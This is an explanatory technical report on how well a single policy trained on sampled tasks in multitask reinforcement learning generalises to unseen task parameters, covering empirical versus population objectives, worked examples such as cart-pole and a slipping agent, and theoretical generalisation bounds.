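# How well one shared policy generalises to unseen task parameters in multitask reinforcement learning

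## What does it mean to train one policy for many tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Such agents have learned to play StarCraft II, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. However, *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) points out that most of these successes relied on highly accurate simulators, and that agents rarely transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in. Much of the field has trained and tested each agent in a single environment. In multitask reinforcement learning, one agent trains on a collection of related tasks, such as walking under different loads, and its designers usually want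 it to handle tasks outside the collection too.

### A single task

Researchers model a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. One example is cart-pole, a control problem from the early 1980s that is still a standard test. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the version used in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), the agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays up. An episode (one run from start to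 finish) lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the pole tips too far.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In current work a neural network usually computes these probabilities, and learning adjusts the network's weights $w$. For cart-pole, the network takes the four numbers that describe the state and outputs a probability for each possible push.

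The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode. Most papers discount it: a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, which keeps the total finite even when an episode never ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect 200-step episode of cart-pole has a return of about 87 instead of 200. Starting states, dynamics and the policy itself may all involve chance, so the figure of interest is the expected return

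$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Policy-gradient algorithms search for weights that make this number large. Such an algorithm runs the current policy for some episodes (each run is a rollout), estimates which small change in the weights would raise the expected return fastest, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and starts again. The estimate comes from the formula

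$$\nabla_w J(\pi_w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable. The algorithm needs no equations of motion for the cart, only rollouts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers these methods, and their many rivals, at book length.

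### A family of tasks

Now let the pole's mass and length vary. Each pair $\theta = (\text{mass}, \text{length})$ fixes one Markov decision process, with the same four state variables, the same pushes and the same reward as every other, but different physics. The pair is the task parameter. A probability distribution $f(\theta)$ over such pairs, the task distribution, then defines a whole family of cart-poles. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the notation: many cart-pole papers use $\theta$ for the pole's angle, and many others use it for the weights of the network.)

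The training tasks can be picked by hand or drawn at random from the family. Valcarcel Macua, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Distributed Actor-Critic Architecture for Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on a grid of 25 tasks, combining five pole masses between 0.1 and 1 with five lengths between 0.05 and 0.5. Packer and colleagues drew a new cart-pole at every reset, varying the length from 0.25 to 0.75, the mass from 0.05 to 0.5, and also the push force. Their agents trained for 15,000 episodes, and so on about 15,000 different cart-poles, one per episode. A hand-picked grid is not strictly a random sample, so statistical guarantees that assume random sampling do not apply to it.

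The designer of a simulator chooses the task distribution $f$, but outside a simulator $f$ may be unknown. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) assume only that tasks in training and in use come from the same distribution, which can have any shape.

### Two averages

Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the task with parameter $\theta$. What the designer wants is a policy with a high average over the whole family:

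$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim f}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big] = \int f(\theta)\, J_\theta(\pi)\, d\theta.$$

This is the population objective. Nobody can usually compute it, because $f$ may be unknown and may cover infinitely many tasks. What training can work with is the average over the $N$ sampled tasks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$:

$$\bar J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{\theta_k}(\pi).$$

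This is the empirical objective. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues use both formulas and call this one the "empirical risk". The generalisation gap of a policy $\pi$ is $\bar J(\pi) - J(\pi)$.

An example from Schnitzer and colleagues illustrates the two averages. An agent must walk five steps to a goal, and at each step it slips with probability $p$, the task parameter, which ends the episode. The best policy always walks towards the goal and succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4, and that the three sampled tasks have $p$ equal to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The policy succeeds on them with probability 0.77, 0.59 and 0.33, so the empirical objective is 0.56, while the population objective is 0.40. The gap of 0.17 (computed before rounding) arises because the sampled tasks are easier than average, even though the policy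 is optimal for every task in the family. A learned policy adds a second source of error, because training selects its weights for their performance on those $N$ tasks.

A published gap between training and test performance is informative only when both averages use the same return. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the training average with discounted returns and the average over the test distribution with undiscounted ones, so part of any difference between them comes from the change of measure. Even when the returns match, a gap of zero does not show that a policy is good, because a policy that acts at random is about equally bad everywhere.

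Training on the empirical objective requires only a small change to the policy-gradient recipe. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_w \bar J(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_w J_{\theta_k}(\pi_w).$$

The algorithm collects rollouts from every sampled task, estimates one gradient per task, and moves the single set of weights along the mean gradient. A central computer can do this, but Valcarcel Macua and colleagues also did it without one. Each of 25 agents took a step on its own task, then averaged its weights with those of its neighbours in a communication network. They prove that, under standard assumptions, all the agents converge to a common policy. Either way, the policy is a compromise between tasks. If a heavy pole needs harder pushes than a light one in the same state, the two tasks' gradients point in different directions and partly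 cancel.

A policy can have a high mean return and still do badly on a few difficult tasks, so some researchers instead maximise the return on the worst task, or the mean over the worst fraction of tasks. Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt, which takes the second approach by updating the policy only on the episodes with the lowest reward.

### What may vary, and what others call it

Pole mass and length change the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, but other parameters change other parts of the process. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in an empty grid whose goal lies to its right in one task and to its left in another. The reward for each move switches between the tasks, but each move still has the same effect on the agent's position. A parameter may also set the starting state, as when a game lays out a new level. Or it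 may affect only the observations, such as the colours in a camera image or the camera's angle, while the underlying problem stays the same.

Some of these kinds of variation are more common in research than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 55 environments suited to this sort of study. The starting state varied in 42 of them, observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19, and many environments varied several at once. Only one varied the dynamics alone, as the cart-pole family does. The dynamics vary less often mostly because rearranging objects or repainting a scene is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable constants.

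Most of this literature calls the set-up a contextual Markov decision process, and calls $\theta$ the context. The name goes back to *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015), which uses the example of a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. The site may not have this information, and it does not change during the visit. The definition still requires the context to stay constant within an episode, though it may change between episodes. Hallak and colleagues kept the context separate from the state because combining them produces one large process made of disconnected pieces. Kirk and colleagues define the full state as the pair of ordinary state and context. Both versions describe the same collection of tasks, but the second makes it explicit that an agent does not observe the full state if it does not observe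 the context. The problem is then partially observable, even if the agent measures every position and velocity exactly.

Several related terms name special cases. In a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, as originally defined, only the dynamics vary between tasks, while in goal-based reinforcement learning only the reward varies. Sim-to-real transfer, in which a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real building, treats reality as one more context. Benjamins and colleagues mention a narrower use of "multitask learning", in which the aim is to learn a fixed set of tasks efficiently, with no particular concern for tasks outside it. In this report, the training tasks are always a sample from a larger family.

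### Using the policy on a task it has not met

After training, a policy can either keep learning on a new $\theta$, by collecting experience and updating its weights, or be used zero-shot, with its weights frozen. *Before We Adapt* (2026) contains an extreme case of zero-shot use, in which two algorithms train for 100,000 steps in a single simulated room ($N = 1$ in the notation above) and the resulting policies are evaluated in other rooms without any adjustment.

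Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons for caring about zero-shot performance. Current algorithms often need too much data, or take too many risks while learning, to train on a real machine, and a policy that has been verified or audited would have to be checked again after every update. Their definition of zero-shot still allows a network with memory to change its behaviour during an episode, as long as its weights stay the same. Packer and colleagues tested a method called RL² that falls just outside this definition because it adapts across episodes. Its weights are also frozen at test time, but its memory carries over between episodes on the new task, and they scored only the last episode.

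The new parameter may come from the same distribution $f$ as the sampled tasks or from a different one, possibly one that produces values $f$ never could. Papers often write $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{eval}}$ for the training and evaluation distributions, as *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) does. The population objective above covers only the case in which the two are the same. They differ widely in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where the cart-pole agent trains on pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and is tested on lengths up to 6.8.

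A task can fall outside the sampled values and still come from the training distribution. If 25 cart-poles are drawn at random, with mass and length independent of each other, the next draw from the same distribution has a pole longer or shorter than all 25 about 8% of the time (exactly 2/26). It falls outside the sampled range in length or mass about 15% of the time. The population objective includes these draws. A task can also fall outside the distribution when each of its parameters is within the sampled range. For example, if long poles were always heavy in training, a long, light pole would be new even if its length and mass were each familiar. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. Packer and colleagues note that very long, light poles are harder to balance, so the missing combination may be the difficult one.

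Packer and colleagues tested PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on six control problems. On average, it succeeded in 71% of test episodes when the training and test parameter ranges were the same. Its combined score was 48% when the ranges differed.

Policies also differ in what they receive as input. A blind policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, receives only the current state, so it must treat a heavy pole and a light one identically whenever their positions and velocities match. A conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, also receives the task parameter, so it can choose different pushes for different poles, though it may still choose badly for a pole it never trained on. A history-using policy receives recent states and actions, from which it can infer the parameter. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tests one such policy on 100 unseen vehicles in a racing task.

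Three questions remain open. How close is the average return on the sampled tasks to the average over the whole distribution, and what can we prove or measure about the difference? Why do policies that do well in training fail on new task parameters, and what reduces these failures? When is one shared policy better than a specialised policy for each task, or a small library of policies?

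## How does the average over sampled tasks relate to the average over all tasks?

The gap between the empirical and population objectives depends on whether the designer chose the policy before seeing the sampled tasks or because it did well on them.

### A policy fixed in advance

Suppose the designer settles on a policy $\pi$ and only then draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ independently from $f$. Each $J_{\theta_k}(\pi)$ is then a random number with mean $J(\pi)$, and so is their average:

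$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar J(\pi)\big] = J(\pi).$$

The empirical objective is an unbiased estimate of the average over all tasks, so it is too high for some samples and too low for others but right on average. Its typical error with $N$ sampled tasks is $\sigma_B/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of $J_\theta(\pi)$ across tasks. For the agent that may slip on its way to a goal, $\sigma_B$ is 0.26. With three sampled tasks the typical error is 0.15, so the gap of 0.17 in that example is typical of chance. The typical error falls to 0.05 with 25 tasks and 0.005 with 2,500. The formula does not include the number of weights in the policy or the number of quantities in $\theta$.

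The same arithmetic applies to supervised learning, where researchers compare a program's average loss on the labelled examples it learned from with its expected loss on new ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that reinforcement learning differs because a policy influences which states it visits, so the distribution of its data shifts whenever the policy changes. But the policy doesn't influence which task it receives, so for generalisation across tasks each task is one data point, and a million time steps on 25 cart-poles are a sample of 25.

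*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) calls this out-of-sample error and distinguishes it from out-of-distribution error, which comes from a change in the task distribution. Sampling more tasks from $f$ reduces only the out-of-sample error.

### A policy chosen on the sampled tasks

Training picks the policy with the highest average on the sampled tasks. Call it $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest population objective in the same class. On every possible sample, $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, because it is the maximiser there. Averaging over samples gives

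$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar J(\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The score on the sampled tasks is therefore optimistic on average. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call the difference between the first two quantities the simulation optimisation bias. They also show that the expected score of the sample's best policy on that sample never rises as $N$ grows. The average over $N+1$ tasks equals the mean of the $N+1$ averages that leave out one task each. A single policy's mean score across these smaller samples cannot exceed the mean score of policies optimised separately for each.

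A small example allows exact calculation. Each task is a number $\theta$, uniform on $[0,1]$. An episode lasts one step, in which a blind policy picks a number $a$ and receives the reward $1-(a-\theta)^2$. The population objective is

$$J(a) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{12} - \big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2,$$

so the best choice is $a = 0.5$, with a return of 0.917. On $N$ sampled tasks with mean $\bar\theta$, the empirical objective is

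$$\bar J(a) = 1 - \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N(\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2 - (a-\bar\theta)^2,$$

and the fitted action is $a = \bar\theta$. The sampled values scatter around their own mean by $\frac{1}{12}\big(1-\frac1N\big)$ on average, slightly less than they scatter around 0.5, and $\bar\theta$ misses 0.5 by a mean squared distance of $\frac{1}{12N}$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar J(\bar\theta)\big] = \tfrac{11}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[J(\bar\theta)\big] = \tfrac{11}{12}-\tfrac{1}{12N}.$$

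| Sampled tasks $N$ | Expected return on the sample | Expected return on the population | Expected gap $1/(6N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.896 | 0.042 |
| 25 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.007 |

Half of the expected gap is overestimation, because the sample score is above 0.917, and the other half is a real loss, because the policy's true return is below 0.917.

Individual samples can differ a lot from these averages. If the four tasks are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the fitted action is 0.4, which scores 0.935 on the sample and 0.907 on the population. If they are 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95, the fitted action is 0.5, which scores 0.819 on the sample and 0.917 on the population. The gap is negative in the second case because the sampled tasks are unusually spread out. With 25 tasks, the sample score of $a=0.5$ has a standard deviation of 0.015, more than twice the expected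 gap. A single training run that does no worse on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that selection did no harm.

The expected gap shrinks as $1/N$, faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ of ordinary sampling error, because the policy has a single adjustable number and the reward is smooth. A policy with many thousands of weights can fit its training tasks in far more ways, so the guarantees for it are weaker.

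With a simulator, training can draw new tasks instead of reusing a fixed set. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), a paper on linear control, notes that domain randomisation (training in a simulator whose physical constants vary at random) usually draws new parameters at every episode. Earlier methods, such as the scenario approach in robust control, fixed the set at the outset. With fresh draws, $N$ grows as long as training continues. Each new task is also drawn after the current policy is set, so the return on it, recorded before the next update, is an unbiased estimate of that policy's population objective. In the example, the mean of the first $n$ numbers, scored on number $n+1$, has exactly the expected return in the table's third column. A learning curve from fresh tasks is therefore noisy but unbiased, while one from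 a fixed set is optimistic. Designers who have only a few hand-built levels or real machines cannot draw fresh tasks in this way.

### Three sources of the shortfall

A trained policy can fall short of the best possible performance for reasons other than a small sample. Let $J^{\text{best}}$ be the average return of an ideal policy that knows $\theta$ and acts optimally in every task, and let $\pi_{\text{out}}$ be the policy that the training algorithm actually delivers. Then

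$$J^{\text{best}} - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) = \underbrace{J^{\text{best}}-J(\pi^*)}_{\text{limited policy class}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{finite task sample}} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{out}})}_{\text{imperfect optimisation}}.$$

In the one-number example, a policy that sees $\theta$ plays $a=\theta$ and gets a return of 1. The best blind policy gets an expected return of 0.917, so the limited class lowers the return by 0.083. Fitting to only four sampled tasks lowers it by another 0.021 on average. If the optimiser also misses the fitted action by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected return falls by a further 0.0225, to 0.873. Of the total loss of 0.127, more tasks would recover at most 0.021 and a better optimiser at most 0.0225.

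The largest part, 0.083, arises because the policy does not observe $\theta$, and giving it $\theta$ as an input removes this part. Here it also removes the sampling error, because the true solution has the form $a = b + c\,\theta$. Fitting a policy of this form to any two different tasks gives $b=0$ and $c=1$, which is perfect on all tasks. In general, a richer policy class reduces the error from the class's limits but tends to increase the error from the finite sample.

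The optimisation term can be negative. Suppose training starts from $a=0.5$ and stops halfway to the fitted action. With four tasks, the expected loss from sampling and optimisation together is then 0.005, compared with 0.021 at the fitted action, so stopping early improves the policy. The starting point here is ideal, and a poor one would reverse the result, but the example shows why a higher score on the sampled tasks does not always mean a better policy.

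Muratore and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a catapult placed at random on Mars or Venus. The policy sets the extension of the catapult's spring without knowing the planet, and aims to minimise the average height of the shot. To imitate an imperfect optimiser, they add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the best setting for the sampled planets. With 30 samples, the resulting shot goes about 4.2 metres higher than it would with the best setting for the true distribution. The simulation optimisation bias is about 0.9 metres, which they interpret as the loss in reality from using the sample's best setting. Strictly, the bias measures optimism, but optimism and loss are nearly equal in smooth problems with large samples, as they are in the one-number example. On that reading, the finite sample accounts for about a fifth of the 4.2 metres, and the error added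 to imitate the optimiser accounts for most of the rest.

### More rollouts or more tasks

In practice nobody knows $J_{\theta_k}(\pi)$ exactly. An evaluator draws $N$ tasks, runs $m$ rollouts on each and averages the $Nm$ returns. For a policy fixed in advance, the variance of this average has two parts:

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Nm}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of expected returns between tasks, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of returns between rollouts on the same task, averaged over tasks. Extra rollouts shrink only the within-task term. As $m$ grows, the estimate converges to the average over these $N$ tasks, but the error $\sigma_B/\sqrt N$ from sampling the tasks remains.

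For the slipping agent, which either reaches the goal (return 1) or does not (return 0), $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.069 and $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.171. With a budget of 2,500 episodes, the typical error is 0.053 for 25 tasks with 100 rollouts each, 0.027 for 100 tasks with 25 rollouts each, and 0.010 for 2,500 tasks with one rollout each. An evaluator who used the first design but treated all 2,500 episodes as independent would report an error of 0.010, less than a fifth of the true figure.

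When new tasks cost nothing, one rollout per task is the best use of a fixed number of episodes. When a new task is expensive, for instance because someone has to build it, repeated rollouts are worthwhile. If a task costs $c_T$ to set up and a rollout costs $c_R$, the best number of rollouts per task is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_T}{c_R}}.$$

For the slipping agent, with tasks that cost as much as 40 rollouts, this comes to about 10.

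Much of the between-task noise cancels when an evaluator compares two policies on the same tasks. In the one-number example, the difference in return between $a=0.5$ and $a=0.4$ has a standard deviation of $0.12/\sqrt N$ if each policy gets its own tasks, and $0.06/\sqrt N$ if both get the same tasks. Muratore and colleagues also give both policies the same random starting states and observation noise by synchronising the simulator's random seeds.

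### Averaging returns and averaging dynamics

So far the averages have been averages of returns. Some researchers instead average the tasks themselves. To derive their algorithm, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues replace the family with a single Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are

$$\bar{\mathcal P}(s'\mid s,a) = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \mathcal P_{\theta_k}(s'\mid s,a).$$

The substitution comes from a standard reformulation of a Markov decision process as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They average the programmes' Lagrangians (functions that combine the objective with the constraints) over the tasks. Transition probabilities enter each Lagrangian linearly, so the average looks like the Lagrangian of one process with averaged transitions. Their conclusion that a solution for the averaged process solves the original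 multitask problem does not follow, because the averaged Lagrangian has one value function and one set of state frequencies for all tasks, while each task has its own.

A two-step example refutes the equivalence. The agent earns 1 if it survives two steps, and its probability of surviving each step is 1 in half of the tasks and 0 in the other half, so the average return is 0.5. In the averaged process, the agent survives each step with probability 0.5, so it survives both with probability 0.25. The results differ because the averaged process in effect draws a new task at every step, whereas a real task keeps its parameter for the whole episode. The discrepancy grows with the horizon. Over ten steps, the true average is still 0.5, but the averaged process gives about 0.001. The discrepancy can also change the agent's decision. If the agent in the two-step example could instead take a certain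 0.4 at the start, planning with the averaged process would lead it to take the 0.4 and lose 0.1 on average.

Sampling more tasks does not fix the error from averaging the dynamics. In the two-step example, averaging the dynamics of $N$ sampled tasks gives a return of $0.25 + 0.25/N$ in expectation. This equals the correct value of 0.5 with one task, but falls to 0.375 with two and approaches 0.25 as $N$ grows. The averaged transition probabilities are unbiased estimates of the population averages, but the return is not a linear function of them.

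Averaging the dynamics can also overestimate the average return. The following example simplifies a test environment from *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025). An agent faces two doors and tries one at each step. In half of the tasks the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and in the other half the right door does. The wrong door leaves the agent where it was. With a discount factor of 0.95, always trying the left door has a return of 19 in half of the tasks and 0 in the rest, an average of 9.5. In the averaged process, each door opens half of the time, so every policy has a return of 18.1, including always trying the left door. This contradicts a lemma in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) that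 the averaged process never overestimates the average return.

The doors also show that the averaged process can miss features of the best policy. Choosing a door at random at each step earns 18.1 on average, while trying the left door once and then the right one earns 18.5. Any single Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, but Labbi and colleagues prove that the best shared policy for a family with differing dynamics may have to be random or depend on history. Jin and colleagues add that the best shared policy can change with the distribution of starting states, which never happens in a single process.

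Averaging the tasks into one process is exact if they differ only in their rewards. A given policy then produces the same distribution of trajectories in every task, so its average return equals its return in one process with the averaged reward, as Labbi and colleagues show. For tasks with different dynamics, Jin and colleagues bound the error by $\gamma\kappa_1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\kappa_1$ is the sum, over all environments and next states, of the distance between each environment's transition probability and the mean, at the worst state and policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if $\kappa_1$ is below about 0.11. In the survival example, $\kappa_1$ is 2 and the bound is 180.

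Which average an algorithm optimises depends on what its agents combine. In Jin and colleagues' QAvg algorithm, each agent keeps a table of estimated returns for every state and action, updates it on its own environment, and periodically averages it with the other agents' tables. They prove that the averaged table converges to the optimal one for the averaged process. In their other algorithm, PAvg, the agents follow the gradients of their own expected returns and average their policies. After $T$ steps, PAvg comes within a multiple of $\kappa_2 + 1/\sqrt T$ of the best average return, where $\kappa_2$ measures the environments' heterogeneity by how far their gradients lie from the mean. More training shrinks the $1/\sqrt T$ term but not $\kappa_2$.

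Maximising the true average is difficult even when all the tasks are known exactly. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, note that the problem is NP-hard, whereas standard methods solve a single Markov decision process efficiently. They describe an approximation that averages the dynamics and the rewards, and a better one, WSU, that keeps a separate value function for each task. WSU works backwards from the last step and picks the action with the highest sum of these values, weighted by the tasks' initial probabilities. These weights ignore the information that the agent's current state gives about its task. Suppose that, after surviving one step in the survival example, the agent may stop and collect 0.6 or continue for 1. Equal weights value continuing at 0.5, so the agent stops, and its average return is 0.3. But an agent that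 has survived one step must be in a task where it survives every step, so continuing would give an average return of 0.5. Su and Petrik's own algorithm, CADP, corrects the weights by tracking the probability of each combination of task and state under the current policy. They prove that it never does worse than WSU, though it may stop at a local maximum.

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues prove convergence for the averaged Lagrangian, with one policy network and one value network for all tasks. They show that the agents agree on common weights and that these weights approach a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer raise the approximate objective. The proof assumes unbiased gradient estimates and a value network that settles to a unique solution for each policy, and they state that neither assumption holds for the deep networks in their experiments. A stationary point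 of the averaged Lagrangian also need not be a stationary point of the average return. The simpler of their two practical algorithms is closer to the original objective than the theory is, because each agent scores its actions by the rewards that actually follow in its own task, up to the end of the episode, and uses the value network only as a baseline to reduce noise. Its updates therefore essentially follow the gradient of the average return. The second algorithm adds up rewards for a fixed number of steps and estimates the remaining rewards with the value network, which assigns a state the same value in every task.

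## What can theory promise for a policy chosen on the sampled tasks?

A generalisation bound limits how much a trained policy's score on its sampled tasks can overstate its score on new ones. Computing it requires only the training tasks. The bounds below assume that the N sampled tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tasks the policy will face in use.

### Counting policies

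Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the designer chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, listed before the tasks arrive. For any single policy, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities) gives

$$\Pr\big(|\bar J(\pi)-J(\pi)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability that at least one policy in the set has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $2|\Pi|e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in $\Pi$ satisfies

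$$|\bar J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Because the inequality holds for all the policies at once, it holds for whichever one the training algorithm picks. It also limits the loss from picking the wrong one: the policy that scores best on the sample has a population objective within twice this margin of the best in $\Pi$. One rollout per task is enough for the proof. With $\delta=0.05$, the margins are:

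| Policies to choose from | N = 25 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0.27 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| A million | 0.59 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| All networks with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each | 67 | 10.5 | 3.3 |

Choosing among a million policies only about doubles the margin compared with a single policy, because the size of the set enters through its logarithm. For a neural network, however, each 32-bit weight adds about 22 to the logarithm, so 10,000 weights require about 11 million tasks for a margin of 0.1. Returns between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the last row of the table is uninformative. The count is wasteful because the proof treats two networks that differ only in the last binary digit of one weight as separate chances of a lucky score, even though they behave almost identically.

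There are many more possible policies when a policy can use memory. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, count the deterministic policies that may use the whole history of an episode, and the logarithm of that number grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, 2 possible costs and only 5 steps, their bound requires about 14 billion tasks to limit the regret (the return lost compared with the best history-using policy) to a tenth of its maximum.

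They also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, each task has a binary number of $H$ digits, and the states the agent visits reveal those digits with high probability. Only the last action matters, and the right choice depends on the task. If the designer samples $2^H$ tasks, about 37% of the possible numbers never come up, and a policy fitted to the sample has no basis for choosing its last action on those tasks. Better guarantees therefore need assumptions about the tasks, or limits on what training may do to the policy.

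### Smooth tasks and smooth policies

A natural assumption is that small changes in a policy's weights cause small changes in its return, but this is hard to use because the data shift whenever the policy changes. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by drawing all the random events of an episode in advance. If $\xi_t$ is the noise at step $t$, the next state is a fixed function $\mathcal T(s_t,\pi(s_t),\xi_t)$, so the policy and the noise together determine the whole episode. The noise can then be treated as the data, and because it doesn't depend on the policy, results from supervised learning apply.

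The proof requires the noise to be independent between episodes but allows it to be correlated within an episode. The task parameter can therefore be treated as a component of the noise that stays constant for the whole episode. When every episode has a new task, the number of episodes in the theorem equals the number of sampled tasks.

The bound on the gap is the Rademacher complexity of the policy class plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. To define the complexity, toss a coin for each sampled task, and let $\sigma_k$ be $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Then

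$$\text{Rad}=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\sigma_k R_k(\pi)\Big],$$

where $R_k(\pi)$ is the return on task $k$. It is large if, for almost any pattern of heads and tails, some policy in the class does well on the heads and badly on the tails. Such a class is flexible enough to fit accidents of the sample. Two networks that behave alike add almost nothing to it.

To turn this into a number, the paper assumes that the transition function, the policy and the reward are all Lipschitz, which means that their outputs change by at most a constant multiple of any change in their inputs. For a policy with $m$ weights, the complexity is then of order $\beta\sqrt{m/N}$, with

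$$\beta = L_r L_{t2}L_{\pi2}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu^t-1}{\nu-1},\qquad \nu=L_{t1}+L_{t2}L_{\pi1}.$$

Here $L_r$ is the constant for the reward, $L_{t1}$ and $L_{t2}$ are the constants for the transition function with respect to the state and the action, and $L_{\pi1}$ and $L_{\pi2}$ are the constants for the policy with respect to the state and the weights. The number $\nu$ is the factor by which a small disturbance of the state can grow in one step. For an undiscounted episode with $T=128$, the sum is about 1,190 if $\nu=0.9$, 8,256 if $\nu=1$, and 22 million if $\nu=1.1$.

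Many common tasks violate the assumptions. The reward in cart-pole stops abruptly when the pole passes a certain angle, and a process with discrete states jumps from one state to another. The bound also still contains the factor $\sqrt m$, which the paper acknowledges makes it extremely large for big networks.

The paper's simulation used 128 training and 128 test episodes of 128 steps each, with random linear dynamics and a network policy whose smoothness depended on a temperature setting. From the least smooth setting to the smoothest, a proxy for the policy's Lipschitz constant fell by a factor of 67, from 2.2 million to 33,000, while the measured generalisation gap fell by only 15%, from 0.554 to 0.471. Smoother policies generalised somewhat better, but the constant was almost useless for predicting the size of the gap.

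### Policies that no single task can change much

Instead of measuring the whole policy class, Tamar and colleagues examine the training procedure. They call it stable if removing one task from the sample changes the resulting policy's loss on any task by at most a small amount $\beta$ (a different quantity from the Lipschitz constant above). A result by Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002 then limits the gap to

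$$2\beta+(4N\beta+B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. If $\beta$ falls as $1/N$, the whole expression falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

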